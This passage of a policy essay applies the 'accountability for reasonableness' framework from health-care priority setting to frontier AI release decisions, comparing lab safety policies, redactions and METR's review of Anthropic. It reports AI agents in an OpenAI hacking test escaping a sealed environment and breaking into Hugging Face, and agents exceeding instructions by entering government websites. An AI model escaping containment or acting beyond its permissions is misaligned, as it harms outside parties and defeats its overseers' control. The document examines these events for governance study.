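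*Promoting community participation in priority setting in district health systems* (Kamuzora, Maluka and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened next, based on 35 interviews, 14 of them held a year after REACT ended. Managers had stairs at the district hospital removed after disabled people complained about them. The hospital also assigned a dedicated doctor to elderly patients and began offering HIV treatment four days a week instead of two. The youth representative pointed out that young people would rather pick up free condoms in bars and guest houses than in clinics, so the district began supplying condoms there.

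These are specific changes that match specific requests, and the researchers saw some of the building work themselves. But the framework may not have caused all of the improvement. The national government was also pressing for better services for the same groups at the time, and some officials credited the district's new health managers with the greater openness. REACT also stationed someone in Mbarali full-time to coach the managers. A district that adopted the four conditions without such help might have given up on community representatives in 2008. Kamuzora and colleagues collected no figures on spending or service use, so the size of the changes is unknown.

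The representatives complained that they often got only a day's notice of a meeting, which left no time to consult the people they spoke for. Some never learned which priorities the district had approved.

Mbarali's health managers did not control most of their budget, so even a fair process could settle only the questions that the ministry had left open. Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues (2010) explain in *Improving district level health planning and priority setting in Tanzania* that the central government fixed the share of its main health grant that each part of the service could receive. The district hospital got 25% to 35% and community initiatives 5% to 10%. Almost all the managers thought that too much money went to things their district did not urgently need.

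Kapiri Mposhi's managers used the framework for problems outside the annual plan. When teams spraying insecticide against malaria performed badly, the managers traced this to unclear hiring criteria. They wrote transparent criteria and asked outsiders to help oversee recruitment. According to Byskov and colleagues, all the applicants accepted the result and the teams' work improved.

### Winning trust

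Trust was part of REACT's full name, and the project's researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each district at the outset, but they never managed to show whether trust changed. *The Need for Global Application of the Accountability for Reasonableness Approach* (Byskov, Maluka and colleagues, 2016), written by members of the project, explains that the early stages left too little time to document effects on quality, equity or trust. The remaining evidence comes from interviews in Mbarali, where most health workers and managers believed that trust had grown because the community now had a say. Others credited a better supply of drugs or the new managers, and one person had seen no change. Many of these people had run the process or taken part in it, and they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

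The Israeli evidence draws on a wider public. Assor and Greenberg interviewed 70 people involved with the committee and analysed 110 opinion pieces and investigative articles from 2010 to 2020, along with six parliamentary debates and three court rulings. Sixty-eight of the articles supported the committee's legitimacy and four disputed it. Every debate and ruling supported it. The reasons people gave were mainly the committee's professionalism and openness, which correspond roughly to the framework's relevance and publicity conditions. One journalist recalled that "we imagined the worst" before the sessions opened, but that reporters then found them rather boring.

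This coverage is the best sign that publicity can earn trust, but it does not show that trust rose. The articles all date from after the committee had begun to open up, so they can be compared only with people's memories of what came before. Press commentary is also weak evidence of what ordinary patients think after a refusal. The committee kept its good reputation while failing almost every part of the appeals condition. Either the public will accept a decision-maker that does not meet all four conditions, or few people had noticed that this one was unmet.

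A better test would compare several bodies of the same kind. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (Kieslich and Littlejohns, 2015) sets out a plan for such a test in England's clinical commissioning groups, which bought health care for their local areas, but reports no results. Kieslich and Littlejohns knew of no earlier study that asked whether the people affected think better of institutions that do well on the four conditions. Their audit tool asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how sure they are that a group upholds each of eight values, four about process, such as transparency and participation, and four about the content of decisions, such as cost-effectiveness and solidarity. The researchers would then interview patients, clinicians and local campaigners to see whether they regarded the high-scoring groups as fairer. They expected some exceptions, since local politics or old grievances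 can make people distrust even a careful decision.

### Improving health

None of these studies shows that the framework made anyone healthier. REACT, which focused on HIV, malaria and emergency care in childbirth, came closest to testing this, but Byskov and colleagues concluded that it was too short to reveal any effect. A longer project would still have had only one district per country and no comparison districts, so any fall in malaria deaths in Mbarali could have been due to a national campaign or a dry year. To isolate the effect of the process, researchers would have to introduce it in some districts before others, ideally in random order, and measure health in all of them.

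The REACT researchers still want health systems everywhere to adopt the framework. In their 2016 article, they suggest that it may even be unethical not to take it beyond the experimental stage. Their results do not support such a strong claim. Managers in four more Tanzanian districts willingly adopted the approach after REACT ended, but the funding stopped and nobody followed up on the preliminary results.

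The framework can also be defended without relying on results like these. Kieslich and Littlejohns report that several colleagues saw an intrinsic value in transparent and accountable decisions, whether or not the public regards them as fair. On this view, a patient who is refused treatment is owed the reasons, even if hearing them changes nothing. That position is respectable, but Daniels and Sabin aimed for more. They wanted to give insurers' decisions a legitimacy that patients could recognise.

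### Fair procedures and conflicting values

Even a body that follows a fair procedure well can apply values that contradict each other. NICE has long defended its decisions by pointing to the four conditions, and it probably comes closer to meeting them than any of the bodies above. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* examines the content of NICE's policy rather than its procedure. Charlton and DiStefano coded 20 NICE documents in force at the end of 2021 and extracted 7 values, 63 principles and 176 standards. Values are broad aims such as fairness, principles explain what those aims require, and standards turn them into working rules such as a cost limit. They then tried to fit the values, principles and standards together and noted where they conflicted.

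Five of the values (fairness, reasonableness, lawfulness, legitimacy and health) supported each other well in the abstract. They clashed when NICE turned them into rules, and the clashes had four main sources.

The first was the cost-effectiveness threshold, which conflicted with NICE's aim that a new drug should do more good than the care it displaces. Charlton and DiStefano put the cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS at £5,000 to £10,000, even lower than the York estimate.

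NICE's rules for giving some patients priority also clashed with each other. Under a rule it has since replaced with severity weights, a life-extending drug could get special treatment if patients typically had 23 months to live, but not if they had 25. The cost limit for a drug could be ten to fifteen times higher if it treated young adults with a very rare disease than if it treated slightly older adults with an equally serious but more common one. NICE also gave extra weight to the months a new drug added to a dying patient's life, but not to what other dying patients lost if the money came out of palliative care.

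Weak evidence was another source of conflict. NICE told committees not to recommend a treatment without enough evidence for a clear decision, yet managed access let them pay for drugs that had only a plausible chance of being good value. The last source was innovation. In some documents, the value of new drugs was the health they would bring, while a 2017 statement gave NICE a part in supporting economic growth and the life sciences industry, which a drug can do without being the best use of the health budget.

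A fair procedure can leave such conflicts unresolved because the relevance condition tests reasons one at a time. Fair-minded people can accept that dying patients deserve special help, that money should go where it does the most good, and that promising drugs deserve a chance. Each of these reasons therefore passes, but the condition includes no rule for combining them.

Publicity and appeals have not reliably exposed the contradictions at NICE, as they ought to over time. The priority rules are in technical documents that few people read, and NICE has not always explained why cancer or rarity should count for more, which is itself a failure of publicity. People cannot appeal on the ground that NICE's values conflict, and the patients who lose care because money goes to an expensive new drug have no organised group to represent them.

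Charlton and DiStefano studied only written policy, and committees may resolve some of the conflicts when they judge individual drugs. Early findings from the two researchers' follow-up work suggest that some conflicts remain.

They also asked why the public still accepts NICE's decisions. Their answer is partly that few people know about the contradictions, and partly that NICE had recommended the drug in some form in 84% of appraisals since 2000. If so, public acceptance is weak evidence that a decision-maker's values are sound. Frequent approvals cannot be the only reason for public acceptance, though, because Israel's committee turns down most of what it considers and has kept its public support.

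## How do frontier labs decide on releases today, and why might the framework fit?

When NICE appraises a drug, academics with no stake in the drug check the manufacturer's evidence, and an independent committee makes the recommendation. At a frontier lab, the company that built the model does most of the checking and makes the decision. The company follows its own safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it must do before developing or releasing a model. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

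### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds at which AI requires stronger precautions. It separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of what other labs do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it thinks every lab should show |
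|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its current protections, including filters on dangerous requests | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on the worst threats | The same, even for well-funded teams |
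| AI has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all its critical AI development, and publish reports that an outsider reviews | Neither attackers, employees nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

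Labs have to judge whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, because none is defined as a test score. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. It relies instead on arguments about the evidence, and concedes that labs may differ over what counts as a good argument. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make a model look safer than it is.

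Anthropic's own experts test the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other staff look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, receive the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk other labs already create.

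Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis at release. The policy therefore lets management approve an ordinary release without anyone else's consent.

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. People took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its other reason, which did not depend on competitors, was that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so could force a very costly pause.

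Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model that posed unacceptable risks, and they expected other labs to use it as an excuse. They became more positive on closer reading. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still wanted firmer commitments, such as requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability level.

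The rewrite also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a more extreme one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

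Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and two of those revisions changed the definition of this acceleration. In April it said it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI improves, not in the productivity of researchers. For example, if computing power and algorithms would each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. In July it added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

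Anthropic published respectable reasons for each change. But published decisions can hardly build up into the case law Daniels hoped for when the lab can change a threshold as its models approach it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, but none of these parties has to consult the people who would bear the risk.

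### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework covers biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

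The committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can also stop a release. It kept this power when the company restructured in 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony.

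This is good evidence that people other than the executives can delay a release at a frontier lab. But outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed or why, so they cannot tell whether it found a serious danger or was waiting for a routine test. The committee's members are also part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff.

Governments can also intervene informally. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

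In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had done serious damage before anyone had decided to release them. During a test of their hacking skills, they escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the decisions that preceded the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on these tests because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

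A standard for release decisions would not have covered any of this. OpenAI exposed Hugging Face to the risk by deciding to run the test, and again by deciding to resume it.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

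Not For Private Gain objected to the timing of OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models. The framework contained none because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, so the company had to improvise them when Astra did. An insurer would be open to the same complaint if it wrote its coverage policy only after a patient had applied.

Later that September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. On 28 September it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to worries that the company's researchers had raised. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the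 company weighed this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, but the company did not specify the standard it had used.

That same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI aspires for these documents to eventually amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

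*Managing frontier AI risk* describes the three stages into which OpenAI had divided the path to release by November. During research, models stay in sealed environments without live internet access. OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended before employees can use it, and adds protections against misuse before the public can use it. A model needs a review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. These changes extend its checks to the decisions that went wrong in the summer, but OpenAI still sets the standard a model has to meet at each stage.

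### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works in a similar way. It defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, for automated AI research and for models that might undermine human control. Staff run tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the developers must write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before the model becomes generally available. The February 2025 version named three internal councils that might do this kind of review. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit committee or Anthropic's trust, so the final decision rests with Google.

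### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

Anthropic's policy partly explains this split. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. At that threshold, it promises protections including filters on dangerous requests and exemptions for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that a filter would block, so it makes sense to offer the same model with and without some of the restrictions. Anthropic judged that Mythos had not reached the next threshold, for novel weapons,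 which would have required the company to extend its protections to more uses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The policy does not explain the cybersecurity safeguards. Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite removed earlier references to them. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model's cybersecurity abilities was probably wise, but someone who had read only the thresholds could not have predicted it. They also could not have cited the thresholds to object if Anthropic had released the unrestricted model to everyone.

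The day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and the pause supports its claim that it might still stop without one. Without a promise, however, the public depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time.

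NICE makes a similar split when it recommends a drug only for the patients in whom the benefit justifies the cost. A patient group that disagrees can read the committee's reasons, and it had a chance to comment on the draft. But a small hospital that wants Mythos, or a water company that fears what a Mythos user could do to its systems, had no chance to comment before Anthropic decided who could have it.

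### The case for the analogy

Wong's proposal to apply accountability for reasonableness to algorithms began with a dispute about fairness. American courts use software to predict which defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that one such program, COMPAS, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims could be true.

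Suppose, to simplify, that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a program labels 80% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly labels 40 people high-risk and wrongly labels 10, which is 20% of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second group, it correctly labels 16 and wrongly labels 4, which is 5% of the 80 who would not have reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can keep all three percentages equal across them.

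Wong concluded that choosing a measure of fairness is a political question, because people can reasonably disagree about which error matters most and better mathematics will not settle the disagreement. Developers cannot avoid the choice, since any program they deploy will satisfy some measures and violate others. Private companies often make this choice for people who had no part in it. Daniels and Sabin had found that American insurers also made decisions over which people could reasonably disagree, on behalf of people who had no part in them, so Wong adopted their four conditions for deciding which measure to use.

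Each step of Wong's argument also applies to the release of a frontier model, though Wong did not discuss such models. Two people can read the same evaluation of Mythos and disagree about whether its value to medical research justifies a small chance that someone uses it to build a weapon. The lab cannot avoid the decision by waiting, since delay also harms the people the model would have helped. The lab makes the decision, though governments sometimes pressure it.

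The framework fits releases less closely in one respect, because much of the dispute about them is over what will happen, whereas the conflict between measures of fairness is a mathematical fact. Engineers who disagree about whether attackers can get around a filter may agree once someone has tested it. A fair procedure can't replace that test, just as deliberation couldn't have replaced the trials of bone marrow transplants. But catastrophes can't be studied in randomised trials, so labs will have to decide while the facts are in doubt. People who agree on the facts can also still differ over how much risk is worth running.

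In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, two philosophers at Google, defend the related idea that AI models should follow principles that come out of a fair process. They think the common standards, that a model should do what its user intends or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when its actions affect several people whose interests conflict. They also think the usual justifications are of the wrong kind, because in a society whose members hold different values, developers owe everyone the model affects a justification that people can accept without first sharing the developers' outlook.

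Their subject is how a model behaves after release. The reasoning applies at least as well to the decision to release it, since anyone owed a justification for how a model treats them is surely owed one for the model being in use at all.

A sceptic can answer that people also disagree about which processes are fair. A worldwide vote, a panel of randomly chosen citizens and a negotiation between governments all have some claim to be fair, and they could produce quite different rules for the same model. Choosing one requires judging whose views count and for how much, which is the sort of question the process was supposed to settle. Daniels had a partial answer in health care. He expected people to agree on a process more easily than on principles, and the members of a health plan or the taxpayers of one country at least form a definite group. A frontier model can affect people everywhere,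 under governments that do not trust each other. The four conditions are easier to accept in this setting because they require less than a full theory of who should decide, but for the same reason they leave the sceptic's question open.

### Refusing a benefit and imposing a risk

The people whom insurers and NICE turn down have a claim on a shared budget, whereas a release can harm people who have no connection with the lab. A woman who wants eribulin has helped to pay for the health service, or is at least entitled to use it, and NICE can tell her that the money will treat someone else with as good a claim. But the employees of Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and someone who has never used a chatbot would be as exposed to an engineered pandemic as the lab's customers.

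This changes what a lab has to justify. An insurer has to explain why it will not help a patient, who goes without treatment if it does nothing. A lab's model harms no one if the lab does nothing, so the lab has to explain why it may put strangers at risk. Most people think putting others at risk needs a stronger justification than declining to help them, just as driving a car across a neighbour's garden needs a much better reason than refusing to lend the neighbour the car.

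It also changes which reasons a lab can give. Daniels and Sabin tied relevance to the goal that members of a health plan share. A lab and a bystander have no common pool of money and may have no common goal. Suppose a model would save each of ten million subscribers an hour a week but very slightly raise the chance of a pandemic. Simply adding up the expected benefits and harms might favour release. Oregon's commission made a similar calculation when it ranked tooth capping above appendectomy, but everyone in that comparison was at least a possible patient. The people who might die in a pandemic include many who would gain nothing from the model.

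Mistakes are also harder to correct. When NICE withdraws a drug, new patients stop receiving it. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot reverse an attack that has already happened or recall a model whose files people have downloaded.

Withholding a model also denies people a benefit, and some of them need it badly. A laboratory that is refused Mythos for research on a rare disease is in much the same position as a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment. Bystanders can benefit too, if the laboratory finds a cure. Most release decisions therefore affect both who gets a benefit and who bears a risk. The four conditions were designed for decisions about benefits. Nuclear plant licensing may be a closer precedent than health insurance for decisions about risk, since neighbours bear much of the risk whether or not they buy the electricity.

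The division of computing power resembles rationing more closely. A lab has a limited number of chips, and while they run safety tests they can't be used to train a better model. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Constantin called this a fifth of the machine, which overstates it, because OpenAI does not monitor everything its chips do. The amount is still large, and it leaves less computing power for other work. OpenAI faced an even plainer choice that month, when much of its research on Astra had to wait for more secure environments. It had to decide which work to move first, much as a hospital decides which patients to treat first. It chose safety and alignment work, so capabilities research waited longer.

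Even so, the teams competing for the chips are inside the company, while many of the people who would benefit from safer models are outside it. The chips are also private property. Taxpayers fund the NHS to treat patients, so a patient who wants a drug can appeal to that purpose. A member of the public who wants a lab to use more of its chips for safety must first explain why they should have a say. Their best answer is probably that the lab is using the rest to build something that could harm them.

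## What would a lab have to publish, and what could it withhold?

When managers in Mbarali posted a notice about buying two dental forceps, villagers learned what the district had decided but not why. A lab that publishes hundreds of test scores without explaining why it thought they were good enough comes little closer to meeting the publicity condition.

### What an outsider needs

A biologist who thought Anthropic was wrong to offer Mythos 5.2 to research organisations would need the release threshold and the evidence to check whether the company had followed its own rule. She would need the threshold as it stood before the company ran its tests, so that she could tell whether anyone had moved it. The evidence would have to include how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and how well the safeguards held up under attack.

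She would need more to argue that the rule was wrong, or that the company had applied it badly. The lab would have to name the options it rejected, such as a smaller group of users or a delay, because a risk that looks acceptable compared with never releasing the model may look needless if the lab could wait two months instead. The lab would also have to give its reasons for accepting the remaining risk, report any serious disagreement among its staff, and explain how the decision fits its earlier ones. Without an explanation of how they fit together, the decisions cannot form the case law that Daniels had in mind.

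Dissent is the most debatable item. NICE's committees normally decide by consensus, and Daniels and Sabin's conditions do not explicitly require anyone to publish a minority view. But release decisions often depend on judgement about limited evidence. If three of a lab's ten biosecurity experts opposed a release, outsiders could not learn that from the test scores. Staff may, however, speak less freely if they expect the public to read their objections. Israel's drug committee publishes transcripts without the speakers' names, and a lab could do the same, although in a small team colleagues would often guess who had objected.

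### What labs publish now

Labs usually publish a system card when they launch a model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which overlap with its system cards but add the company's view of the overall risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with Californian and European law, covers its risk assessments and reports. The table compares what the two companies promise in their policies, though an individual system card may include more than that.

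| What an outsider needs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Published, without the tests that would show a model has crossed it | Published as tiers with examples, without the scores that would signal a new tier |
| Evidence | Test results and safeguards for each model covered, with redactions | Details of its assessments, at launch |
| Options rejected | No general promise | No promise |
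| Reasons | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why | The company writes a justification but does not promise to publish it |
| Dissent | Internal criticism goes to management, the board and the trust | No promise |
| Fit with earlier decisions | Notable changes in safeguards, missed safety goals, changes to the policy | Important changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |

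OpenAI's unpublished justification would be especially useful to a critic because it has to include the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument would no longer hold. NICE publishes similar information for drugs in managed access, and OpenAI already has it on file for its models.

A lab can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Although Anthropic had not asked it to comment on specific redactions, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public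 could not see, including internal tests and the survey, and gave only summaries of the results. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in a risk report, but that promise does not cover evidence that its staff never put in the draft. Both kinds of omission make the conclusion equally hard to check, so a lab should have to list both.

### Grounds for withholding

Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons to redact, and allows for others. Most disputes about a release will concern dangerous technical detail, security, trade secrets or information that would speed up rivals. The publicity condition is supposed to let people find out why they must bear a risk, check that the lab is consistent, and challenge it. A redaction is compatible with the condition if people can still do all three.

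Labs can most easily justify withholding dangerous technical detail. The biologist needs to know how often novices succeeded at a laboratory task with and without the model's help, but not the instructions they followed. In some fields the lab itself lacks the evidence. OpenAI points out, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In such cases a lab should disclose how little it knows, since that would not help anyone build a bomb.

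Security is also a good reason to withhold information, but usually only for a time. If a lab published a working method of getting past its filters, attackers would use it, so the lab can wait to describe the method until it has fixed the weakness. But the strength of the filters may be the lab's whole argument for releasing the model, and it can still publish how many people attacked them, for how long and with what success. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the lab is taking a sensible precaution or hiding a bad result.

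Withholding trade secrets is harder to defend because it protects the lab rather than the people at risk. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, discusses a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court could not verify the program's method because it was a trade secret, but still let judges use the scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not let a score determine the sentence. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the program if given access, so disclosure would have solved most of the problem. A warning is a weak substitute because it doesn't help defendants show that their own scores are wrong.

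NICE also keeps companies' discounts confidential, which benefits patients if the secrecy persuades a company to lower its price. But someone who never uses a lab's products gains nothing from its trade secrets. If the case for a release depends on a trade secret, the lab should at least have to show the secret to a reviewer who agrees to keep it confidential.

The concern about rivals is more complicated. Suppose a lab finds a way to train models with half the computing power. Publishing the method would help every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards, so a bystander who fears rapid progress has their own reason to want it kept secret. Fair-minded people could accept that reason. But secrecy also protects the lab's commercial lead, and the lab decides which information is too useful to share. The same reason could also justify hiding nearly all the evidence on how much AI is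 speeding up research, because that evidence tends to reveal how the lab achieved the speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

This ground for secrecy had its largest test so far in November 2026, when METR published its estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with a total effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

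METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate drew partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

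Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can follow its argument from benchmarks, but METR also relied on evidence they cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

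The redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted this but accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. The loss is serious because anyone worried about the acceleration will want to know whether it can continue, and without the analysis they have only METR's conclusion.

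METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An honest summary would have been nearly as good as the original if the evidence had been clear, but here the conclusion depended on the reviewer's judgement. Another careful reviewer might have reached a different conclusion, and METR's own team was not unanimous.

The assessment also revealed that Anthropic's public risk report in August was more certain than the private version, which no redaction could excuse. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated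 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is a doubling, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to that. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have admitted this uncertainty without giving competitors anything useful. Outsiders learned how the two versions of the report differed only because METR had read both.

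Anthropic's policy gives the company an incentive to judge that its models fall below the threshold. A heavily redacted risk report automatically needs an outside review only if it covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold. Otherwise, the company can redact its evidence that the model falls short without showing it to a reviewer, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The automatic requirement should matter more now that Anthropic has said it has met the threshold.

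On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic asking to see what METR saw. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted version because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

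Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a case for not publishing the material did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. His reasoning is sound, because competitors learn nothing from a document that the committee keeps secret. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a parliamentary committee may be less practised at secrecy than an evaluator. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level its staff refer to unreleased models only by codename. The risk of a leak would be a reasonable concern, but it is not among the reasons White gave, and the committee could try to address it.

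### The working model in the Eisai case

English courts settled a similar dispute between NICE and Eisai. NICE had restricted Eisai's Alzheimer's drug donepezil to patients with moderate disease, based partly on an economic model. It gave the company a read-only copy of the model, so Eisai could not change an assumption and see the effect on the cost per QALY. The High Court accepted NICE's refusal to hand over a working version, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal overturned that part of the ruling. The judges held that a public body must enable the people it consults to respond intelligently, and that Eisai could not do so without properly testing the model. NICE pointed out how much else it disclosed. The judges agreed that it was unusually open, but thought this made the one exception stand out.

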